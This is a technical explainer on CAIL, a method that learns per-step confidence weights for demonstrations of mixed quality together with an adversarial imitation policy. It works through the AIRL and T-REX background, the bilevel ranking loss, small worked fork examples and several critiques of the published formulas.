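# Learning confidence weights for demonstrations together with the policy in adversarial imitation

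## Imitating demonstrations of mixed quality

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm or a simulated walker, learns a task from recordings of someone or something performing it, called demonstrations. Most methods assume that an expert made every demonstration, but this is rarely true of real collections. The people who contribute to them vary in skill, and the demonstrations can range from near-perfect performances to outright failures. One remedy is to give each demonstration, or each step of one, a confidence weight, a number that scales how much it counts in training. Somebody then has to choose the weights, which is often as hard as finding good demonstrations. In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) proposed CAIL, a method that learns the weights together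 with the behaviour and needs only a ranking of a few demonstrations to do so.

### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ (for a robot arm, its joint angles and the position of the target). It takes an action $a_t$, receives a number $R(s_t,a_t)$, the reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory $\xi$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a demonstration is a trajectory that somebody recorded. The return of a trajectory adds up its rewards,

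$$\eta_\xi = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected return $\eta_\pi$ of a policy is its average return over many runs. In imitation learning the task has a reward function, but the learner never sees it.

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with the same discounting:

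$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Multiplying the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$ by $1-\gamma$ gives a probability distribution over state-action pairs. We can estimate this distribution from recorded trajectories by counting discounted visits. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on two facts about the occupancy measure. First, the expected return is a sum over it, $\eta_\pi = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$. Second, policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, and dividing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers the only policy with that measure. A learner that reproduces a demonstrator's occupancy measure therefore reproduces the demonstrator's policy and return without access to the reward.

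### A discriminator and a policy trained against each other

Matching the measure exactly is a bad idea in practice, because a finite set of recordings omits most state-action pairs and an exact match would prevent the policy from ever visiting them. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, instead minimises a smooth distance between the two distributions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which it estimates with a classifier.

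In each iteration, the current policy runs in the environment and produces state-action pairs. A neural network, the discriminator $D$, takes a training step towards telling these pairs from the demonstrated ones. Its output lies between 0 and 1, with values near 1 meaning "demonstrated" here (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels). The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step with the discriminator's output as its reward signal, which pushes it towards pairs that look demonstrated. The two training steps alternate until the discriminator can no longer tell the policy's pairs from the demonstrated ones.

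At that point $D$ equals one half everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward function. Their own method, AIRL, runs the same loop but fixes the form of the discriminator,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a|s)},$$

and trains the policy on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which works out to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$. The discriminator still ends at one half, but $f$ does not go flat. At the optimum it equals the log-probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, so the expert's preferred actions score higher than the others. AIRL thus leaves behind a learned reward that one can add up along any trajectory, including trajectories that the policy never produced. CAIL uses AIRL as its imitation learner for exactly this reason.

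### What happens when the demonstrators disagree

Suppose a robot starts every run at a fork. Turning left reaches the goal and earns a reward of 10, turning right reaches a dead end and earns 0, and the run ends after either turn. An expert who always turns left contributed 20 of 100 demonstrations, and a novice who always turns right contributed the other 80. The occupancy measure of all 100 demonstrations puts 0.2 on turning left and 0.8 on turning right. Adversarial imitation, when it works perfectly, returns a policy with those same frequencies, so the robot's expected return is 2.

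The result holds beyond this small example. Ho and Ermon note that the valid occupancy measures are the non-negative functions that satisfy one linear equation per state, which requires discounted visits to the state to equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. A weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so a mixture of demonstrators always corresponds to a single policy. Since the return is linear in the occupancy measure, that policy earns the weighted average of the demonstrators' returns. A better discriminator or more demonstrations in the same proportions only bring the learner closer to that average. Zhang and colleagues describe plain AIRL settling at about that level in one of their training runs.

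If each left turn in the example gets a weight of 5 and each right turn a weight of 0, the reweighted distribution puts probability $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ on turning left, so imitating it recovers the expert's policy.

Weighting single steps can produce a policy better than any of the demonstrations. Suppose a path has two forks, with one point for the correct turn at each, and both turns at the first fork lead to the second. Ann turns correctly at the first fork and wrongly at the second, and Ben does the reverse, so each earns 1. Weighting whole demonstrations doesn't help, because every blend of Ann and Ben also earns 1. But a weight of 2 on each correct turn and 0 on each wrong one produces a policy that earns 2. The claim that CAIL learns well even from collections with no optimal demonstration rests on the hope of combining good steps in this way. However, Ann's and Ben's runs have the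 same return, so ranking them by return doesn't show which turns deserve the weight.

### Confidence labels and rankings

Determining the confidence weights requires some information about quality from outside the recordings. In the fork data, the novice's behaviour is the most common, and nothing in the recordings shows that it is worse, so a method that favours common behaviour would give the novice's demonstrations more weight.

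Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, get it from confidence labels. They model the collection as a mixture $p = \alpha\, p_{\text{opt}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{non}}$, where $\alpha$ is the share that comes from an optimal policy. An annotator gives some of the state-action pairs a score $r(s,a)$, the probability that the pair came from that optimal policy. Bayes' rule then yields

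$$p_{\text{opt}}(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{\alpha}\,p(s,a),$$

so a weight of $r/\alpha$ on each pair turns the mixture into the distribution of the optimal policy. At the fork $r$ is 1 for left and 0 for right, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and the weights come out as the 5 and 0 above.

Wu and colleagues built two methods on this. 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning) trains a classifier on the labelled and unlabelled pairs together, uses it to predict the missing scores, and then runs GAIL on the weighted data. IC-GAIL skips the classifier and uses the labels to reconstruct the non-optimal part of the mixture, leaving the policy to supply the optimal part. In their experiments, IC-GAIL converged more slowly than 2IWIL but performed better in the end.

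They argue for labels on the grounds that judging is easier than doing. A basketball fan, for example, can tell good play from bad without being able to play. That seems right for coarse judgements, but the method requires numerical scores. Zhang and colleagues object that such scores are hard to collect and vary with temperament, since a cautious annotator will score the same demonstration lower than an optimistic one. The score is also a probability relative to the collection, and the same good action deserves a lower score where the novices take it more often, so strictly an annotator who had not seen the rest of the data could not give the right score.

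Rankings ask for less. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which takes trajectories in order from worst to best and fits a reward function $\hat r$ to the order. For two trajectories $i$ and $j$ it models the probability that $j$ is the better one as

$$\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in i}\hat r(s) + \exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}$$

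and trains $\hat r$ to make the given order likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning on $\hat r$ then produces the policy. T-REX does not imitate anybody, so the average return of the demonstrators puts no ceiling on it. Brown and colleagues draw the contrast as one between a reward that justifies the demonstrations and one that explains their ranking. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour look optimal, for example, yet a single pair of unequally ranked trajectories rules it out.

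The weak point is extrapolation, because $\hat r$ has to be accurate in states that the ranked trajectories never reached. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward fitted to a handful of rankings may not be. The small number of rankings is only part of the problem, however, because CAIL's own ranked sets are about as small as the smallest in T-REX's simulated locomotion tests. Those held nine trajectories, which Brown and colleagues cut into 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets. The two methods differ in how much they rely on the rankings. In T-REX the rankings alone shape the reward, whereas CAIL learns its reward by imitating the whole collection and uses the rankings only to adjust the weights.

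### One optimisation problem inside another

CAIL thus weights demonstrations as 2IWIL does and takes its outside information in the form T-REX uses. It connects the two through bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another that must be solved before any candidate solution to the outer problem can be scored. A familiar example is choosing how strongly to penalise complexity in a statistical model. One fits the model to training data at each candidate strength, scores each fitted model on held-out data, and keeps the strength with the best score.

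In CAIL the confidence weights $\beta(s,a)$ take the place of the penalty strength. Writing $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy and the discriminator, the two problems are

$$\theta^*(\beta) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta;\beta), \qquad \beta^*_{\text{out}} = \arg\min_\beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta^*(\beta)).$$

The inner loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ is AIRL's imitation loss on the weighted demonstrations. The outer loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ sums the learned reward along each ranked trajectory and penalises every pair whose totals are in the wrong order. Solving the inner problem fully would require a complete imitation run for each setting of the weights, so CAIL alternates small steps on the two problems.

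Zhang and colleagues define the ideal weights differently. They multiply the demonstrations' distribution by $\beta$, treat the product as the distribution of a new policy, and call $\beta$ optimal when that policy has the highest possible expected return. (Not every $\beta$ corresponds to a policy, because the product can violate the linear equations that occupancy measures obey.) The learner has no access to the return, so it minimises the outer loss instead. The definitions don't guarantee that the weights that minimise this loss are the ideal ones.

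### What CAIL starts from, and what it claimed to remove

Zhang and Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University and Cao and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford presented CAIL at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Cao's Stanford dissertation, *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2022), places it after an approach that used each demonstration's return as its confidence. That approach corrected for the starting position, because a car that begins one step from its goal earns more than a car that begins far away, even when both drive perfectly. It also needed a numerical return for every demonstration. Many tasks have no reward function to compute one, so CAIL used rankings instead.

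The method takes a large set of demonstrations of unknown and varying quality, and a small set that someone has ranked by true return. The weights and the reward function are both unknown. In one of the simulated tasks, the large set holds 200 trajectories of 50 steps, and the ranked set holds ten of them. The 10,000 state-action pairs each have their own weight, but the ranking gives only 45 pairwise comparisons. These are too few to determine the weights, so most of the information has to come from the inner learner, which trains on all the demonstrations.

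Zhang and colleagues list requirements of earlier methods that theirs avoids. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL need confidence labels. Other weighting methods need either a majority of good demonstrations or the reward of every demonstration. D-REX and SSRR, two successors of T-REX, produce their own rankings by adding noise to demonstrations. They assume that noise makes a demonstration worse, which can be false for a demonstration that already does worse than random behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also present CAIL as a general framework that accepts any imitation algorithm with a compatible outer loss. The compatibility condition rules out some pairings. The version they built pairs AIRL with a ranking loss, which would not work with a fully trained GAIL discriminator because its output is one half everywhere and gives no reward to rank with.

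They concede that the collection must still contain some useful behaviour, and that the demonstrators and the learner must share the same dynamics, meaning that the same action has the same effect for both. Rankings may also be harder to obtain than they seem. At NeurIPS two years later, Cai, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* that annotators often cannot rank two demonstrations unless they differ widely in quality. CAIL's ranked set assumes an annotator without that limitation.

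## Adversarial imitation from weighted demonstrations

The ranking affects CAIL's policy only through the confidence weights. With the weights held fixed, CAIL is the same as AIRL except that each demonstrated state-action pair counts in the discriminator's training in proportion to its weight.

### One pass through the inner loop

Zhang and colleagues build the inner learner from three small neural networks: the policy, the discriminator, and a critic that estimates future reward from a given state. Training repeats five steps.

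1. Draw a batch of some thousands of demonstrated state-action pairs, together with their current weights.
2. Run the policy in the environment and record the pairs it produces. These carry no weights.
3. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises its output on the demonstrated pairs, more strongly where the weight is high, and lowers it on the policy's pairs.
4. Compute the learned reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ for each of the policy's pairs.
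5. Update the policy on these rewards with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can shift the policy's action probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues write the losses for the discriminator and the policy (the "generator", hence $G$) as

$$\mathcal{L}^D_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\beta p_d}[-\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}[-\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

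$$\mathcal{L}^G_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}[\log D(s,a)-\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

where $p_d$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the demonstrations. The weights appear only in the first term of the discriminator's loss, so they reach the policy only by changing the discriminator. The formula suggests drawing pairs from the reweighted distribution. In the implementation the loss on each pair is multiplied by its weight instead, which has the same expected value and keeps $\beta$ in the loss as an ordinary factor.

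The second loss has the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues have the policy minimise it, but $\log D - \log(1-D)$ is 2.2 where $D$ is 0.9 and $-2.2$ where $D$ is 0.1, so a policy that minimised it would move away from behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. AIRL's algorithm uses the same expression as a reward, which the policy maximises. Fu and colleagues make a similar mistake in the background section of the AIRL paper, where they print the reward with its sign reversed, contradicting their own algorithm and appendix. CAIL's policies did learn their tasks, so its error is almost certainly only in the paper and not in the code.

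Even with the sign corrected, the two networks have opposing objectives. The inner problem is therefore a two-player game whose solution is an equilibrium, although the bilevel formula describes it as minimising one loss over all the parameters $\theta$.

### How a weight changes the reward

Suppose the discriminator can take any value at any pair. We can then find its best output one pair at a time. The terms of the loss that involve a given pair are

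$$-\beta p_d \log D - p_\pi \log(1-D),$$

where $p_\pi$ is how often the policy produces that pair. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $\beta p_d/D = p_\pi/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^* = \frac{\beta p_d}{\beta p_d + p_\pi}, \qquad \log D^* - \log(1-D^*) = \log\beta + \log\frac{p_d}{p_\pi}.$$

The weight adds $\log\beta$ to the reward. For a fixed policy, halving the weight of a pair lowers its reward by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, doubling the weight raises it by the same amount, and a weight of zero makes the reward minus infinity. With a negative weight on a pair, the discriminator could lower its loss without limit by sending $D$ to zero at that pair. Zhang and colleagues define $\beta$ as any real number, so an implementation needs to keep it nonnegative.

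The fork from the previous section shows the effect. The expert's left turns make up 20% of the demonstrations and the novice's right turns make up 80%. Suppose the expert's weight is 3, the novice's is 0.5, and the policy starts by turning each way half the time.

| | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demonstrations | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight | 3 | 0.5 |
| Weighted share | 0.6 | 0.4 |
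| First reward without weights | −0.92 | +0.47 |
| First reward with weights | +0.18 | −0.22 |

Without weights, the first rewards push the policy towards the dead end. The weights add 1.10 to the reward for turning left and subtract 0.69 from the reward for turning right, so the first rewards favour the left turn instead. The policy turns left more often until it does so 60% of the time. Its frequencies then match the weighted shares, both rewards are zero, and the expected return is 6, compared with 2 for unweighted imitation.

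The policy stops at 60% because the reward equals $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$, and the second term is larger for actions the policy rarely takes. Fu and colleagues show that, summed over a trajectory, this term rewards the policy for staying random. Adversarial imitation therefore reproduces the weighted mixture instead of picking the best action in it. The robot will turn left every time only if the weight on the right turn falls to zero.

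None of this depends on where the weights come from. Wu and colleagues use the same weighted loss in 2IWIL with weights from confidence labels, and *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) computes weights from the discriminator and the policy, without labels.

### Common mistakes and rare successes

Because the weight multiplies a frequency, a common bad action can outweigh a rare good one. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to 2IWIL in *PN-GAIL*. In their example, the better of two actions in a state has a confidence score of 0.8 and the worse one 0.2, but the demonstrators chose the worse one five times as often. The worse action then counts for $0.2 \times 5 = 1.0$ in the discriminator's loss, and the better one for 0.8.

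This is a flaw when annotators treat the score as a grade for quality, which seems the more natural way for a person to score. But if the 0.2 and 0.8 are accurate probabilities that a pair came from the optimal policy, as Wu and colleagues intend, then by Bayes' rule the optimal policy takes the two actions in the ratio 1.0 to 0.8, and the loss is correct.

Liu and colleagues address this problem by counting each demonstrated pair partly as a negative example. A pair with score $r$ contributes $r$ to the demonstrated side of the discriminator's loss and $1-r$ to the policy's side. With the best discriminator for this loss, the odds $D/(1-D)$ cannot exceed $r/(1-r)$, however often the demonstrators chose the action. This limit is 4 for the better action and 0.25 for the worse one.

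CAIL has no such cap, and it learns its weights instead of using assigned scores, so they can make up for differences in frequency. At the fork, the learned reward favours the left turn once its weight is more than four times that of the right turn. Minimising the outer loss has to produce that ratio. If the weights start out equal, they have to move further the more the bad demonstrations outnumber the good ones.

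### Why the weights average 1

Zhang and colleagues rescale the weights before using them. If the collection holds $n$ state-action pairs, each weight $\beta$ becomes $n\beta/\sum\beta$, so the mean is always 1 and $\beta p_d$ is a proper probability distribution. 2IWIL does the same by dividing each score by $\alpha$, which it estimates as the mean of the scores.

Without the rescaling, multiplying every weight by a constant $c$ would add $\log c$ to every reward. This is harmless when every run has the same length. But in one of CAIL's simulated tasks, a four-legged robot called Ant has to run forward, and a run ends early if the robot falls. If all the weights drifted down to 0.1, a policy that matched the demonstrations perfectly would get a reward of about $-2.3$ at every step, and could get a higher total reward by falling immediately.

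Because the weights are rescaled, they reflect only the relative quality of the demonstrations and cannot indicate that none of the data is worth copying. If every demonstration is equally poor, the rescaled weights are all 1, and the learner imitates the collection as faithfully as it would imitate an expert. If half the pairs have a raw weight of 0.1 and the other half 0.05, they enter the loss as 1.33 and 0.67. Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL in Ant with the optimal demonstrations removed, but the remaining ones came from four policies of differing quality, so the experiment did not cover the case where all demonstrations are equally poor.

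Rescaling also means that raising some weights lowers all the others. A group that makes up a fifth of the collection can have an average weight of at most 5, which it reaches only when every other weight is zero.

### Why CAIL needs AIRL's form of discriminator

The outer loss needs a learned reward that still differs between good and bad actions once training succeeds. At that point, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere in both GAIL and AIRL, so the reward that trains the policy is the same for every state-action pair, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ in GAIL and zero in AIRL. In AIRL, however, the learned part of the discriminator, $f$, still ranks good actions above bad ones.

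Equating AIRL's reward $f - \log\pi(a|s)$ with the best reward derived above gives

$$f^*(s,a) = \log\beta(s,a) + \log p_d(s,a) - \log p_\pi(s),$$

where $p_\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$. At the fork, where every run starts in the same state, $f$ ends at $\log 0.6 = -0.51$ for the left turn and $\log 0.4 = -0.92$ for the right. The difference between them still reflects the weights after the policy has stopped changing. Halving the left turn's weight relative to the right's would lower its advantage by 0.69 for good.

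CAIL's outer loss must therefore use $f$, not the policy's training reward. Zhang and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but they write the learned reward as a function of the discriminator's parameters alone. This fits $f$ but not $f - \log\pi(a|s)$, which also depends on the policy.

A GAIL discriminator would be of some use early in training, because its output still differs between state-action pairs and CAIL updates the weights while the inner learner is far from finished. These differences reflect how far the policy is from the weighted demonstrations, so they would fade as the imitation improved. One could also recover $f$ from GAIL by adding $\log\pi(a|s)$ to the discriminator's log-odds, but AIRL has the advantage of learning $f$ directly as one network.

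Fu and colleagues compared AIRL and GAIL on four simulated tasks with 50 expert demonstrations each, and found a negligible difference in imitation quality. For example, AIRL scored 1,840 to GAIL's 1,643 on Half-Cheetah, and 1,239 to GAIL's 1,359 on Ant.

Once the policy matches the weighted demonstrations, $f$ is the log-probability of each action under that policy, so as a reward it rates actions only by how typical they are of the weighted demonstrators. Fu and colleagues found that a reward of this kind can fail when the environment changes. When they learned a reward in a maze and then moved the walls, a new policy trained on that reward followed the old path, which was now blocked. They proposed a second form of $f$ with a separate term for the value of each state, which can recover the true reward when that reward depends only on the state. CAIL's losses use the simpler form, but CAIL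 assumes that the learner and the demonstrators face the same dynamics, so this failure does not affect it directly.

### One weight per step, per run or per person

CAIL gives each state-action pair its own weight, which means 10,000 weights in Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-link arm has to reach a target. Weighting whole demonstrations would require 200 weights, and weighting demonstrators would require five, because Zhang and colleagues drew the demonstrations from five policies.

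The argument for weighting individual steps is that good and bad steps occur in the same run. Wu and colleagues point out that professional basketball games contain about 14 turnovers each. With a single weight for a whole game, a learner would have to keep the turnovers or discard the good play around them. Some methods use coarser information. VILD, for instance, which Liu and colleagues describe as estimating demonstration quality and reward together, assumes that worse demonstrations are noisier. This assumption fails for a demonstrator who makes the same mistake consistently.

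However, a ranking too small to determine 10,000 weights could plausibly determine five, one per policy. As evidence that CAIL's weights are right, Zhang and colleagues plot the average weight for each of the five policies, and the averages rise with the policies' returns. One weight per policy would have produced the same result, so the plot does not support the claim that CAIL identifies the good steps within a run.

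Weights on single steps can also define distributions that no policy can produce. If every demonstration by the same person has the same weight, the result is a blend of the demonstrators, which some policy can always produce. Suppose instead that the weights vary by step, and that every run consists of one step through a hallway and one through a room. Weights of 0.2 on the hallway and 1.8 on the room average 1, but matching them would require a policy to spend a tenth of its steps in the hallway, and every run has to spend half of them there. The discriminator can therefore never settle at one half. The reward and $f$ both stay at $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$ in the hallway and $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$ in the room. The robot still walks through the hallway because there is nothing else to imitate, so the weights change the learned reward but not the behaviour.

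### When the discriminator is a real network

The $\log\beta$ result assumes that the discriminator can take any value at any pair and that we know $p_d$ and $p_\pi$ exactly. With finite data we have only samples from these distributions. Joint angles and speeds are continuous, so a demonstrated pair and a pair from the policy are almost never identical. An unrestricted discriminator could therefore output 1 on every demonstrated pair and 0 on every pair from the policy. Its loss would be zero for any positive weights, so the weights would have no effect.

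The weights do have an effect in practice because the network is limited. CAIL's discriminator has two hidden layers of 100 units and has to give similar outputs to similar pairs, so the weights' effect depends roughly on their average over similar pairs. Two nearly identical pairs with weights 2 and 0 act much like two pairs with weight 1, so the 10,000 weights have fewer than 10,000 independent effects.

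Many adversarial methods also limit the reward on purpose. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, give the usual motive as preventing the reward from fitting a finite set of demonstrations too closely. They study a penalty on the square of the reward, averaged over the expert's and the learner's pairs. With weighted demonstrations, equal shares and a penalty of strength 1, the best reward works out to

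$$\frac{2(\beta p_d - p_\pi)}{\beta p_d + p_\pi}.$$

Halving the weight where the policy matches the demonstrations lowers this reward by 0.67, nearly the same as before, but a weight of zero now gives $-2$ instead of minus infinity. Small weight adjustments therefore have similar effects under both rewards, while removing a demonstration entirely has a much milder effect under the penalty.

### What reweighting cannot add

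Weights multiply the frequencies of demonstrated state-action pairs, so they cannot add a pair that nobody demonstrated. If all 100 demonstrators at the fork had turned right, no setting of the weights would produce a left turn. In the ideal case, the reward for any undemonstrated pair is minus infinity. A real network gives some credit to actions close to the demonstrated ones, so the policy can deviate slightly, but the inner loss does not push those deviations in a useful direction. T-REX can in principle do better, because a reward fitted to a ranking can assign its highest values to states that none of the trajectories reached.

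Weighting also requires the demonstrations to include a good action in, or close to, every state that the good policy would visit. In the example of Ann and Ben, weighting could combine Ann's first turn with Ben's second because both turns at the first fork led to the same place. If Ann's correct turn had led somewhere Ben never went, no demonstration would have shown the correct next step.

Concentrating the weight also leaves the discriminator with less data. If 40 of 200 demonstrations have a weight of 5 and the rest have none, it learns from only those 40. For their regularised form of adversarial imitation, Zhou and colleagues prove a bound in which the error from finite demonstrations is inversely proportional to the number of expert trajectories. If roughly the same holds for weighted data, discarding four fifths of the demonstrations would make that part of the error about five times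 as large. When the demonstrations differ little in quality, it can therefore be better to keep some weight on the mediocre ones.

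## Scoring the learner against ranked trajectories

The inner learner imitates whatever mixture the weights define, so the weights have to be evaluated outside it. CAIL does this with an outer loss that compares the learned reward with the order of the ranked trajectories.

### The ranking loss

For each ranked trajectory $i$, Zhang and colleagues compute a learned return,

$$\eta'_i = \sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t,a_t),$$

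which is the definition of the true return with the learned reward $f$ in place of $R$. They then compare the trajectories two at a time. Let $z$ be the learned return of the truly better trajectory minus that of the worse one, so that $z$ is positive when the learned order is right. The outer loss is the sum over all pairs of

$$\mathrm{RK}(z) = \begin{cases} -z & \text{if } z < -\epsilon \\ (z-\epsilon)^2/(4\epsilon) & \text{if } -\epsilon \le z \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } z > \epsilon \end{cases}$$

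with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$.

Outside the narrow middle band, this is a hinge loss with a margin of zero. A margin is the minimum lead the better trajectory needs to avoid a penalty. The loss is zero for a pair in the right order and equals the size of the gap for a pair in the wrong order. The plain hinge has a corner at $z=0$, where its slope jumps from $-1$ to 0, but the convergence proofs assume a slope that changes gradually. The parabola in the middle band removes the corner because its slope rises steadily from $-1$ to 0.

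The published formula mishandles ties in the true returns. It marks a pair with $+1$ if the first trajectory is strictly better and with $-1$ otherwise, so it treats the second trajectory as better when the two are tied. This rarely matters when returns vary continuously. But if runs are labeled only as successes or failures, the loss would push the learned return of one success above that of another for no reason, so an implementation should leave out tied pairs.

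### A worked example

Suppose the true order from best to worst is A, B, C, and the learned returns are 5, 6 and 1. A trails B by 1, which adds 1 to the loss. A leads C by 4 and B leads C by 5, so those pairs add nothing and the loss is 1. Its gradient pushes A's return up and B's down at the same rate, and leaves C's alone.

If every reward is multiplied by 0.001, the learned returns are 0.005, 0.006 and 0.001. The order is as wrong as before, but the loss is only 0.001. The outer loss can therefore fall without more pairs being in order, so it would be safer to count the misordered pairs as well. The inner loss limits this shrinkage because it ties $f$ to the log-probabilities of actions.

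If the reward is the same everywhere and the three runs are equally long, all the totals tie. Each pair then adds $\epsilon/4 = 2.5\times10^{-6}$ to the loss, for a total of $7.5\times10^{-6}$. With the plain hinge, the loss would be exactly zero. This reward contains no information about quality, yet its loss is about 130,000 times smaller than that of the reward that put two of the three pairs in the right order. Training would still move away from the tie. The slope there is $-\tfrac12$ for each pair, so the gradient raises A's total and lowers C's until they separate.

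### Where the gradient vanishes

Once the better trajectory's learned return is higher by more than $\epsilon$ in every pair, the loss and its gradient are zero, however large the difference. The weights therefore stop changing whether the learned returns are 1.00004, 1.00002 and 1 or 100, 50 and 0.

The fork from the earlier sections shows how early this can happen. Suppose the ranked set contains one left turn and one right turn, and the inner learner trains to convergence for each setting of the weights. With equal weights, $f$ is $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ for the left turn and $\log 0.8 = -0.22$ for the right, so the loss is 1.39 and its gradient raises the left turn's weight. The loss reaches zero once the left turn's weighted share passes one half. At that point the trained robot earns slightly more than 5, while the ideal weights of 5 and 0 would earn it 10. Weights of 3 and 0.5, which earn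 6, also have zero loss, so the gradient doesn't move them closer to the ideal.

A positive margin would move the stopping point. With a margin of 1, the loss would stay above zero until the left turn's share reached 73%, which gives a return of 7.3. But choosing a margin means deciding how far apart two demonstrations should be, and a ranking doesn't contain that information.

In actual training the stopping point is less sharp, because CAIL doesn't wait for the inner learner to converge. The discriminator changes at every iteration, so a correctly ranked pair of trajectories can become misranked, and the weights then start changing again.

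### Comparison with T-REX's likelihood loss

For each pair of trajectories, T-REX's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that its model assigns to the true order, which equals $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the gap.

| Learned returns of A, B, C | CAIL's loss | T-REX's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 1 | 1 | 1.338 |
| 0.005, 0.006, 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.075 |
| All equal | 0.0000075 | 2.079 |
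| 6, 5, 1 | 0 | 0.338 |
| 60, 50, 10 | 0 | 0.00005 |

Each tied pair adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to T-REX's loss, so shrinking the reward towards a constant raises the loss in this example. The slope is never exactly zero, and even when every pair is in the right order, a larger gap between the predicted returns lowers the loss further.

At the fork, T-REX's likelihood loss would have pushed the weights all the way to the ideal ones. Because $f$ converges to the logarithm of each turn's weighted share, T-REX's probability that the left turn is better equals the left turn's share. With weights of 3 and 0.5, the loss is $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$, and it keeps falling until the robot always turns left.

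This advantage shrinks on long runs. If $f$ favours the better run by 0.1 per step, the undiscounted gap after 50 steps is 5 and the slope of the likelihood loss has shrunk to $-0.007$, so the weights would barely move from there. The likelihood loss also needs no smoothing. Its slope changes by at most 1/4 per unit of gap, compared with 50,000 inside the band of the smoothed hinge. Zhang and colleagues describe their loss as a revised version of a widely used ranking loss and do not compare it with the likelihood loss.

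### What the score measures

The outer loss depends only on the discriminator's parameters and the stored trajectories. According to the caption of the overview figure in Zhang and colleagues' paper, the updated learner generates new trajectories and the outer loss evaluates them, but the formula contains no such trajectories. The policy affects the loss only indirectly, because the discriminator trains on the pairs the policy produces. Replacing a trained policy with a random one would leave the outer loss the same if the discriminator were unchanged.

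The loss is still arguably informative about the policy. At convergence, the learned return of a stored run is the discounted log-probability of its actions under the policy, so the loss is low when the policy is more likely to act as in the better runs than as in the worse ones. But this holds only at convergence, and only in states that the ranked runs visited. If a walker stumbled on its third step into a posture absent from those runs and fell, the loss would not penalize it.

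The score also gives little information about individual steps. In a misordered pair, the gradient raises the learned reward of every step in the better run by the same amount, apart from discounting, and lowers it for every step in the worse run. A clumsy step in a good run is therefore raised as much as the step that made the run good. Information about individual steps has to come from comparisons across runs, for instance when the clumsy step also occurs in several bad ones. Discounting makes later steps count for less, as in the true return. With the common discount factor of 0.99, a step 500 steps into a run has less than a hundredth of the first step's weight.

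Trajectory length also affects the ranking, because the learned return sums the reward over steps instead of averaging it. Bad runs in Ant tend to be short, because a fall ends them. If $f$ is about $-0.5$ at every step, then without discounting a 100-step run totals $-50$ and a run that ends in a fall after 20 steps totals $-10$, so the worse run ranks higher. If $f$ is about $+0.5$, the ranking is correct, even though the reward contains no information about how well the robot moves.

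Finally, the ranked trajectories are a subset of the demonstrations, so they have their own weights and the discriminator trains on them. A good score on them is therefore weaker evidence than a good score on held-out trajectories.

### Scoring the policy's own runs

Scoring the policy directly would require someone to judge its new runs, because the ranking covers only stored ones. CAIL's inner loop already runs the policy in the environment thousands of times, so the judging would be the only extra work. A judgement can be as simple as whether the run succeeded.

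Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, built a method on this kind of signal. Their policies learn by behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, without a discriminator. They use an influence function, a standard tool for estimating how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. For a demonstration $\xi$ with extra weight $w$ in the training loss, the effect on the expected return $J$ is

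$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = -\nabla_\theta J^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\xi).$$

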